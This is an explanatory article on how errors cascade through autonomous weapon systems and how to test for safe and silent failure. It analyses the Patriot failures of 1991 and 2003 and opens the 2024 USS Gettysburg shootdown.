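# Cascading failures in autonomous military systems: safe failure, silent failure, and how to test for each

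## Background: how an error spreads through a weapon system, and what safe and silent failure mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further instructions. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. US warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that shoots at incoming missiles, for decades, and Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, counted it among the autonomous defences already in service. The sensors, computers and launchers in any such weapon form a chain, and each uses the output of the one before it. In a cascading failure, one part malfunctions and produces bad data, and the next part acts on that data even though it may be working correctly itself.

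A cascade sometimes ends when a check catches numbers that make no sense, and the weapon stops and alerts its crew. If no check catches them, the weapon carries on with every indicator showing normal.

### The chain from sensor to weapon

Air defence shows the chain clearly. It has five links: sense, track, classify, decide and act.

A radar sends out pulses, picks up the echoes and produces a list of detections, each with a time, direction and distance. These detections don't yet distinguish a bomber from a flock of geese. Tracking software groups detections that seem to come from one object into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and, once there is evidence for it, identity. Classification software compares the track with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles, checks for any reply from IFF (identification friend or foe, the coded radio replies by which aircraft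 show that they are friendly), and assigns a label. The decision stage may be software, an officer, or software whose proposals an officer approves. It checks the label against the rules for opening fire and sends an order to the launcher, which carries it out.

Each handover passes on less information than the one before. Thousands of echoes become a few numbers, then a label, then a yes or no. An officer near the end of the chain sees the label "hostile missile" but usually cannot see that it is based on, say, four poor echoes.

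Real systems add loops to this straight line. In the American Patriot system, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a radar detects and identifies targets and sends data to a computer control station, which manages the launch. The missile flies towards an intercept point that the computer calculated before firing, receives corrections by radio on the way, and uses its own radar for the last stretch. The missile therefore still depends on the ground radar in flight, and a bad reading can affect it both before and after launch.

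Newer systems also bring data from more sources into the start of the chain. Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software, draws on drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic-warfare feeds and reports that civilians send through chatbots, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Having more sources lets the software compare one with another, but it also creates more places for wrong data to enter. Once the software has merged everything into one picture, it can be hard to tell which source a given symbol came from.

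Official definitions depend on one step in the chain, the choice of target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". A semi-autonomous system may find, track and rank candidates by itself, but it is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system in which a person can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

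That wording dates from January 2023, and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days. The classes are also harder to separate than they look. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The Altius can run a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each strike. Human approval can thus be a setting or a standing order, and a setting can be wrong.

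### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard engineering definitions of fault, error and failure. A fault is the underlying defect or disturbance, such as a coding mistake, a cracked part or a burst of jamming. An error is a wrong value or state that the fault has produced inside the system. A failure occurs when the system's outward behaviour departs from what it should do. A fault can lie dormant for years before some input activates it, and an error can stay latent, meaning present but undetected.

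An invented case shows how the three connect. A missile battery guards an airfield. A technician replaces the tilt sensor on its radar but leaves an old correction in place, so every elevation angle comes out two degrees too high. This error makes an aircraft appear about 1,400 metres too high at a distance of 40 kilometres, and about 700 metres too high at 20 kilometres. A chartered cargo aircraft with no military IFF approaches the airfield at 250 metres a second. It takes 80 seconds to fly from 40 kilometres away to 20, and in that time its height on the radar falls by about 700 metres, even though it is flying level.

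| Link | Fault it meets | Error inside it | Failure it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Correction two degrees off | Wrong elevation angle | Heights that are too great, by less and less |
| Tracker | Wrong heights | False rate of descent | Track of an aircraft losing about 9 metres a second |
| Classifier | False descent | Match with the stored pattern "attack run" | Label "hostile" |
| Decision software | Wrong label | Cargo aircraft on the target list | Order to fire |
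| Launcher | Wrong order | Wrong target data in the missile | Missile launched at the cargo aircraft |

The entry in the last column of one row of the table is the fault in the next row. Avižienis and colleagues describe this step in general terms. When an error reaches the point where component A delivers its service to component B, A has failed, and its failure is an external fault for B.

Only the radar has a defect. The tracker, the classifier, the decision software and the launcher all work as specified, and each would pass a test on its own. Even a test of the radar could miss the defect. The same two-degree error shifts the measured position of a mast two kilometres away by 70 metres, which a busy technician might mistake for noise.

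Many errors never get this far. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons, the system's structure and its behaviour. The structural reason is mainly redundancy. For example, a second radar with its own tilt sensor would show the aircraft at a different height, and the mismatch could raise an alarm. The behavioural reason is that the system may never use the wrong value, or may overwrite it in time. If the cargo aircraft had turned away at 45 kilometres, nobody would have learned of the bad correction that day.

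An external fault can harm a system only through a weakness in it, which the same paper calls a vulnerability. In the airfield case, the vulnerability is that the tracker accepts any height without checking whether it is plausible. More generally, Hall wrote that machines lack common sense and a frame of reference against which to measure faulty data. An air traffic controller with the day's flight list would have found a diving cargo aircraft odd, but the tracker has no such list unless someone builds one in.

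### How errors spread

In the airfield case, the error spreads by the simplest route, with each link passing wrong data to the next. The data look normal at every step because they have the right format, arrive on time, and contain values that a real aircraft could produce, so a check for corrupted or missing messages does not detect the error.

An error can also spread by switching the system into the wrong mode. Most weapons have several operating modes (standby, manual, automatic, return to base), and each applies different rules to the same data. Suppose the battery needs an officer's approval to fire on aircraft but fires on missiles automatically. If a classifier mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the battery fires without consulting the officer, who might have questioned the label. A small error in height usually produces a small error in the track, but one that pushes the height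 across a threshold for changing modes abruptly changes how the system behaves from then on.

Several parts can also fail from a single cause, without an error passing from one to the next. This is called a common-cause failure. For example, two radars may take their position from the same satellite signal, or two computers may run the same program with the same mistake in it. Avižienis and colleagues point out that faults with a common cause tend to produce similar errors, which a detection mechanism cannot tell apart. If the airfield's second radar had come from the same technician with the same stale correction, the two radars would have agreed, and their agreement would have been taken as confirmation that both were correct.

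The last route is through the operator. Designers often count the operator as the final check, but an operator who sees only the display has no evidence beyond what the chain has already delivered. People are also bad at monitoring. Brookings cites John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's studies of Patriot accidents. Hawley said designers often automate a task because the machine presumably does it better, then leave a human to notice when it does not. He judged humans very poor at that role.

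Avižienis and colleagues define trust, for systems in general, as accepted dependence. They measure A's trust in B by how far A lacks the means to tolerate B's failures. By that measure, an operator with no radio link to headquarters and no other view of the airspace trusts the display completely, even if the operator privately doubts it.

### Failing safely and failing silently

A safe state is a condition in which a failed system does the least harm, such as stopped, disarmed or under manual control. A fail-safe system is designed to enter a safe state when a failure is detected. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential task after a failure, usually because a spare component takes over. Flight controls need to be fail-operational because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

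A fail-safe arrangement works only if the system detects the failure. The airfield battery might have a sound routine for shutting down when its radar fails, with an alarm and a locked launcher, but the routine would never run because no part of the system registers that the radar has failed.

In a silent failure, a system keeps giving wrong output, or stops doing its job, without warning. The term is easy to confuse with "fail-silent", which means nearly the opposite. A fail-silent component stops sending output when it fails, which designers want because it then cannot pass wrong data to its neighbours. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for the case in which no service arrives at all, and they call a failure without a warning "unsignaled". Outside that taxonomy, "silent failure" generally means the unsignaled kind, which is the dangerous one.

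A fail-silent radar can also cause a silent failure of the battery. Suppose the airfield radar cuts its own output when a self-test finds the bad correction. If the tracker has a time limit, the screen shows "radar lost" within seconds and the crew knows it has lost the radar. Without a time limit, the tracker may keep moving each track forward at its last known speed, so the crew sees aircraft continuing on course long after the real ones have turned or landed. A frozen picture can also cause a silent failure, because if there is nothing on it, it looks exactly like an empty sky.

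Alarms can also fail, either by missing a real problem or by sounding when nothing is wrong. Making an alarm more sensitive reduces missed problems but increases false alarms, and crews who hear false alarms every night learn to switch the alarm off.

### Why the safe state of a weapon depends on its task

For most machines the safe state is obvious. A lift stops and a signal turns red. For a weapon, the safe state depends on what is approaching. Holding fire is safe if the target is a friendly aircraft, but if it is a missile aimed at a barracks, a battery that holds fire leaves the people inside unprotected.

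A rough sum shows how the balance moves. Let *p* be the probability that the approaching object is friendly, *F* the number of people aboard if it is, and *D* the number who will die on the ground if it is hostile and the battery does not fire. Assume that a shot always hits. Firing then costs *pF* lives on average and holding fire costs (1 − *p*)*D*, so holding fire is the safer choice when

*p* > *D* / (*F* + *D*).

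With two people in the aircraft and eighteen at risk on the ground, the threshold is 18/20, so the crew would have to be more than 90% sure that the aircraft was friendly before holding fire became the safer choice. If the battery protects only an unmanned radar, *D* is zero and holding fire is always safer. Every army's rules for opening fire weigh much more than a count of lives, but the calculation shows why a designer cannot fix the safe state in advance. It depends on what the battery protects and what is in the sky that day. The crew's estimate of *p* also comes from the same chain that may have failed. In the airfield case, the false descent lowers *p* and makes firing look like the cautious choice.

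The Department of Defense takes the same view in its definition of failure. It says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and expressly excludes reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The definition does not set the acceptable level, which is a judgement for commanders and not something an engineer can calculate.

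One option is to have fewer people depend on the weapon for protection. Larry Lewis, an analyst whose 2019 study for the Center for Naval Analyses is discussed by Brookings, argued for letting machines bear more of the risk. An unmanned vehicle can wait, or move closer for a better look, and if the threat turns out to be real, only the vehicle is lost. *D* is near zero in this case, so the argument is strong. It is much weaker for a gun on a warship, where the crew is a few metres away and a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last five kilometres in under 17 seconds.

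The safe state also differs from link to link. A radar can stop transmitting and raise an alarm, and a launcher can lock. A missile already in flight can do neither, so its safest option is to destroy itself or steer toward empty ground.

### Checks between the links, and how to test them

The usual defence against a cascade is to put a check at each interface, the point where one link hands over to the next. Suppose there are three interfaces and the check at each catches 90% of the errors that reach it. If the checks are independent, an error gets past all three with probability

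0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Three independent checks that each catch 90% of errors let ten errors in 10,000 through. If all three rest on the same assumption, for instance that the radar's height readings are right, about 1,000 get through. The first check misses an error because the assumption is false, and the other two miss it for the same reason. Each check still catches 90% of errors when an engineer tests it alone, so separate tests can't distinguish this design from one with independent checks.

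If just 1% of errors are of a kind that none of the three checks can catch, then the share of errors that pass is at least ten times the 0.1% expected if the checks failed independently, however well they do on the rest.

To learn which of these situations a real system is in, engineers have to test the whole chain with fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults or wrong data into a system to see how it responds. In the airfield case, a tester would enter the two-degree mistake on purpose and fly an aircraft past. A safety invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "the launcher never fires at an aircraft that has given a valid IFF reply". A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test run passed or failed. Detection coverage is the share of faults or failures that a check or test detects, so a check that flags 90 of 100 injected faults has 90% coverage.

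The choice of oracle can determine whether a test detects a failure. An oracle that checks only for crashed programs and missing messages would pass the airfield battery, since every program ran and every message arrived. The IFF invariant would also pass it, because the cargo aircraft had no IFF and gave no reply. An oracle that compares the battery's track with the aircraft's own record of its height would fail it within a minute. Coverage figures have a similar weakness, because they cover only the faults that somebody thought to inject. A team that had never considered a wrong tilt correction could report 90% coverage in good faith without knowing how the battery would behave with one.

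## The Patriot air defence system in 1991 and 2003

The American Patriot system has failed in both of the ways an air defence weapon can, by not firing at an enemy threat and by firing at friendly aircraft. In February 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing the three men aboard. None of the published investigations records an alarm warning a Patriot crew that its equipment was giving it wrong information.

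### How a battery works, and what its modes leave to the crew

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office's report on the 1991 failure, describes a Patriot battery as having a radar, a crewed control station, eight launchers and communications equipment. A battalion usually has six batteries, and its Information Coordination Center directs them and connects them to other units. The weapons control computer both tracks and classifies objects, and shows the crew an icon for the type of object each track best matches. If a track meets the conditions for firing, the battery can launch.

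Who decides to launch depends on the mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the engagement but cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can still abort a missile in flight. If the crew does nothing, the battery therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but shoots in automatic mode.

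Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much more cluttered airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another, and when the Army first fielded it in the 1980s, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to automatic in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. Hawley objects that the mode is close to all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way. The capability remains in service, and ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

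### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

Patriot's designers expected it to be used in Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army put it on fixed sites, left it running for days and used it against Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about five times the speed of sound. The longer running time and faster targets both increased the effect of a small timing fault in the software.

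The fault mattered because the system uses elapsed time to confirm a target. When the radar first detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later. It then processes only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If there is an object inside the gate, the system classifies it as a Scud and continues tracking it. The computer calculates the predicted position by multiplying the object's speed by the elapsed time and adding the result to its last known position, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

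The internal clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after one hour it stood at 36,000. To use that count in the prediction, the computer had to convert it to seconds by multiplying by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is the endless fraction 0.000110011001100..., much as a third is 0.333... in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the fraction had to be cut short. GAO gives no value for the stored constant, but its published errors fit a tenth cut off after 23 binary places, presumably with the remaining bit for the sign. That makes the constant 838,860/8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046, so each tick loses about 0.0000000954 of a second.

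A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, so the lag by then is

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A third of a second is a long time for a Scud. GAO worked out the effect for several running times:

| Hours running | True time (seconds) | Computer's time (seconds) | Lag (seconds) | Approximate shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 3,599.9966 | 0.0034 | 7 |
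| 8 | 28,800 | 28,799.9725 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 72,000 | 71,999.9313 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 172,800 | 172,799.8352 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 259,200 | 259,199.7528 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 360,000 | 359,999.6567 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column is the lag multiplied by a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,700 metres a second. At that speed the final shift would be about 575 metres. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system stops tracking a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift is five times that at either speed, so the difference doesn't change the outcome. For an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour, the gate would have shifted by only about nine metres after four hours of running, so the fault had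 little effect in the kind of war the designers expected.

The shifts in the table equal the target's speed multiplied by the clock's whole accumulated lag. The prediction uses elapsed time, the difference between two readings, so if both readings had lagged by the same third of a second, the error would have cancelled out. One of the two times must therefore have been right, or nearly so, while the other contained the error. GAO does not identify which.

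Alpha Battery, which was assigned to protect Dhahran Air Base, had been running for more than 100 hours by the evening of the attack. Its radar searched the wrong part of the sky for the incoming Scud, found nothing and did not track it. A working system should also find nothing when the first detection was false, so the result did not indicate a fault. The battery never fired. The Scud killed 28 people in the barracks and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

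Other people could see the missile coming. Major Larry Hollars, the battalion commander, watched on a monitor in his bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base, about 19 seconds away at a Scud's speed, according to Army press statements described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991) includes a second-hand summary of an Aviation Week article. According to the summary, the crew received a warning by voice and data while their own system displayed no Scud. The summary wrongly blames the missile's unusual speed, but a Scud missing from the display fits GAO's account of the range gate.

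The Project Office had known about the shift since 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the gate had moved by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, but they wrote a correction anyway and released it on 16 February in a new version of the software. On 21 February they sent users a message saying that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that new software was on its way, but they did not define "very long". Air and ground transport took time to arrange in wartime, and the software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

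The number missing from the message could be calculated from the Israeli data. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour, so it reaches 50% after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not done this calculation. On these figures, Alpha Battery lost the ability to track a Scud more than three days before the attack without anyone knowing.

Restarting the system would have corrected the problem in 60 to 90 seconds by resetting the clock to zero. A crew that restarted it every eight hours would have lost less than five minutes of operation a day and kept the shift under 55 metres.

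The Israelis had found the error because they attached data recorders to their batteries. Patriot had no internal recorder, and American commanders chose not to use portable ones because they believed a recorder might shut the system down without warning. Their concern was reasonable, but a crew would notice a shutdown, and without recorders the commanders lost the best way to find failures that a crew would not notice.

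### Identification friend or foe, and the Tornado

The Army had more confidence in the Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 war, although nobody had established how well the system had worked. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports an early claim that Patriots had downed 41 out of 42 Scuds, but a congressional panel concluded in 1992 that they had downed no more than four of 47. The Pentagon then spent about $3 billion improving and expanding the system.

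For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries and four allies deployed another 22. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described their task as defence against ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. Over 30 days, the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties through the same airspace in that time.

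IFF was supposed to protect those aircraft. An interrogator on the ground or in another aircraft sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes five modes, which can work together or alone. Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, is unencrypted, and Mode 4 is encrypted. A correct reply, especially an encrypted one, is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code.

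The Tornado, a two-seat bomber with the serial number ZG710, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003. (It was still 22 March in London, so accounts give both dates.) A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile was heading straight for it. The system interrogated the track and received no reply. The crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet as the aircraft began its descent, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

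Presenting the inquiry's findings to Parliament, the defence minister Caplin (2004) said that, as in most aircraft accidents, no single cause was to blame. Several layers of protection should have stopped the shot.

The transponder failed first. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any interrogation during the mission. It considered a failed power supply the most likely explanation, and certain power failures in that installation did not show up in the cockpit. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a warning light that the power failure had disabled. The navigator checked the switches at the right times and found them correctly set. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but crews could use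 it only if they knew their IFF had failed. The transponder was fail-silent, but without a working warning this became a silent failure that neither the aircrew nor the battery's operators knew about.

Mode 1 might have given the battery a second chance to identify the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. How much more likely depends on what had failed. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it would not have replied to a Mode 1 interrogation either.

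The classification software then misclassified the aircraft as a missile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. An RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria in use.

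One of those criteria was the lack of an IFF reply, so the broken transponder helped to produce the label "anti-radiation missile" and then appeared to confirm it when the system interrogated the track. The crew may have seen the flight profile, the label and the missing reply as separate pieces of evidence, but the label and the missing reply both depended on the same broken transponder. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

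The decision then fell to the crew, which had about a minute to make it, according to the inquiry. Hawley later put the time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. FlightGlobal reports that the crew was newly trained, was monitoring up to 50 tracks and had shot down a real ballistic missile the day before. The Army taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on spotting false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

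The crew also could not check its own readings against a wider air picture. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could contact its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. Better communications would probably have let the crew identify the Tornado as friendly even without a working IFF. The inquiry believed that the missing equipment might also explain why the Mode 1 codes never arrived, in which case one late shipment weakened two protections. The planners of the return route had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account, so the aircraft came within range while flying at the published heights and speeds.

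American investigators found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within existing procedures and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The head of RAF Strike Command called for two simple repairs. One was a challenge-and-response IFF check for every aircraft after take-off, which would catch a transponder that works on the ground but fails in flight. The other was a change to the Tornado's wiring so that the cockpit warning comes on in every failure mode.

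### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day later, on 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar had picked him up but may have thought it was Iraqi. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken shelter from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. The official accounts do not mention this, so the claim should be given little weight.

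Pilots had started to treat Patriot as a threat. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth as saying that more than a few crews dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called the radar control aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

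White died on 2 April. He was one of two F/A-18 pilots returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after bombing Baghdad, and their route took them over a Patriot battalion near Karbala. An E-3, an aircraft that carries a large surveillance radar, was tracking both fighters and reporting them as friendly over the network. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknowns. Its software did not connect its own tracks with the E-3's, according to CNA (2018), so it did not use the identification that could have saved White.

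A battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Its battalion's Information Coordination Center accepted the report, and seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also classified the track as a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary as saying that the reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

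Accounts differ on the order that followed. According to the Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, commanders had told their units after the loss of the Tornado to keep the launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. The battalion's tactical director now gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know that this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Hawley's version is more convincing because CNA also describes an automatic engagement a few seconds after the launchers' status changed.

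In that account, the safeguard contributed to the failure. Standby prevented accidental shots, but it also turned the order to bring up the launchers into an order to fire, though its name suggested something milder. If the commanders had put the batteries in semi-automatic mode instead, the same order would have brought up the launchers and left a person to decide whether to fire, though this would have somewhat slowed the response to a real missile.

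Nobody has established what the radars detected. Hawley attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference and believes that the interceptor, searching with its own radar for a missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18. CNA says that the system misclassified the aircraft itself. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review that the radars of neighbouring batteries had interfered with one another and created false targets, which the computers then associated with real aircraft nearby. The Defense Science Board said that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the 2003 incidents. If Postol is right, this was a common-cause failure, and the second battery's report was not independent evidence of a missile.

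CNA's study lists several points at which the death could have been prevented before the few seconds in which the tactical director gave his order. Planners put Patriot batteries near Karbala and set up no corridors for aircraft returning to base. The E-3's crew did not work with the batteries to build a common picture, and Patriot operators had not been taught to compare outside reports with their own tracks. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary also said, without giving details, that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Central Command, which ran the war, decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

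The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. It protected pilots but accepted the risk that a missile would get through, as one had at Dhahran in 1991. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody was harmed as a result.

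### What the investigations found

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already shown this, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second was that air defence systems did not share and match their tracks, although planners tended to assume they did, so a battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone". This weakness persisted after the war. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg also had a poor picture of the air around it when it shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024. The third was the way Patriot itself worked. Its largely automatic procedures and trusting operators suited a heavy missile attack, but in the Iraq war there were about 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile.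 The panel wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so friendly fire made up 18% of the total (Hawley, 2007). Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how a crew could be alert at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley reports the laboratory's answer in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.

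That figure is compatible with software that very rarely made a fatal mistake. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. But there were only nine real missiles, so two false ones were enough to make

2 / (2 + 9) = 18%

of all engagements wrong. To bring the share below 1% in the same traffic, the batteries would have had to fire on fewer than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties. A classifier can look excellent in tests with plenty of targets and still produce a dangerous proportion of bad shots when enemies are rare, and a crew that has learnt to trust the label has no feeling for the difference.

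Operational tests before 2003 showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training and procedures did not cover it. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the classifier's errors, but Hawley writes that nobody tested this assumption. The Army's evaluation methods contributed to the problem. Testers treated soldiers' performance as secondary and relied heavily on questionnaires, which can't reveal problems that the soldiers don't know about.

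### Can a person back up a machine that is nearly always right?

Hawley's case against relying on the operator goes further than the remark about poor monitoring that Brookings cites. When a machine takes over a task, the operator has less to do but more indicators to watch, and people cannot stay alert for hours while nothing happens. Each uneventful day also gives operators more reason to trust the machine, so they stop making checks that seem pointless. They lose practice in the work itself, and the better the automation, the less practice they get. When something does go wrong, they notice it late and need time to understand it before they can act. The cases that reach them are also those the machine handles badly, which tend to be unusual and ambiguous.

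On this view, the crews of 2003 behaved predictably. Hawley had made the argument in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him after the war that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Its success is some evidence for the theory, though it predicted the type of accident and not its timing or frequency. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

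Better crew training could help considerably. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, cites the F/A-18 as a case of overconfidence and says that exercises can remedy it if they combine hands-on experience with assessments of how the system performs in practice. The Army's own investigators criticised its training as "rote drills", and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. Operators who had learnt to look for the friendly report from the E-3 could have found it. Since 2003 the Army has added similar incidents to its training and has taught operators how to question the system's classifications.

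In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software, written largely to correct the failures of 2003, along with a larger command team meant to give decision-makers a better view of the airspace. Friendly-fire shots, and the lost or mismatched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. But Hawley, who had watched the unit prepare, reports that the soldiers completed the scheduled training events without reaching the required standard. Three years after killing three allied airmen, and with its own researchers watching, the Army had still failed to provide good training, so the test can't show that good training fails.

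A decade later he wrote that the same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not been trained for. Training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Lewis's remedy has therefore never been fully tried. Hawley accepts that some organisations keep people reliable in complex and unpredictable work, and gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks as examples. But he thinks constant wariness is difficult for any crew to sustain, and doubts that ordinary Army practice can produce it.

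Training also can't supply time or information. It would probably have helped more with the F/A-18, where the evidence was on the network and the fatal order came from a misunderstanding of the battery's mode, than with the Tornado. In the Tornado case, the battery crew had at most a minute to decide, no wider picture and no reply from the aircraft's transponder. A safe return corridor away from the batteries would have protected both aircraft better than training, because it would not have depended on anyone being alert in the middle of the night.

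An alert operator at Dhahran would have seen nothing wrong on the battery's own equipment, except perhaps that a Scud reported by others was missing from the screen, with seconds left to act. A written instruction to restart the computer every eight hours would have prevented the failure. The crew could have followed it without vigilance or judgement, but somebody first had to know about the fault and work out how often to restart.

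## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of a US Navy fighter, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed its target and the second narrowly missed. All four aviators survived. Several of the cruiser's means of telling friend from enemy worked only part of the time, and the sailors on duty did not know how little they could rely on them. No single fault on the ship was as serious as the clock error that alone blinded a Patriot battery at Dhahran.

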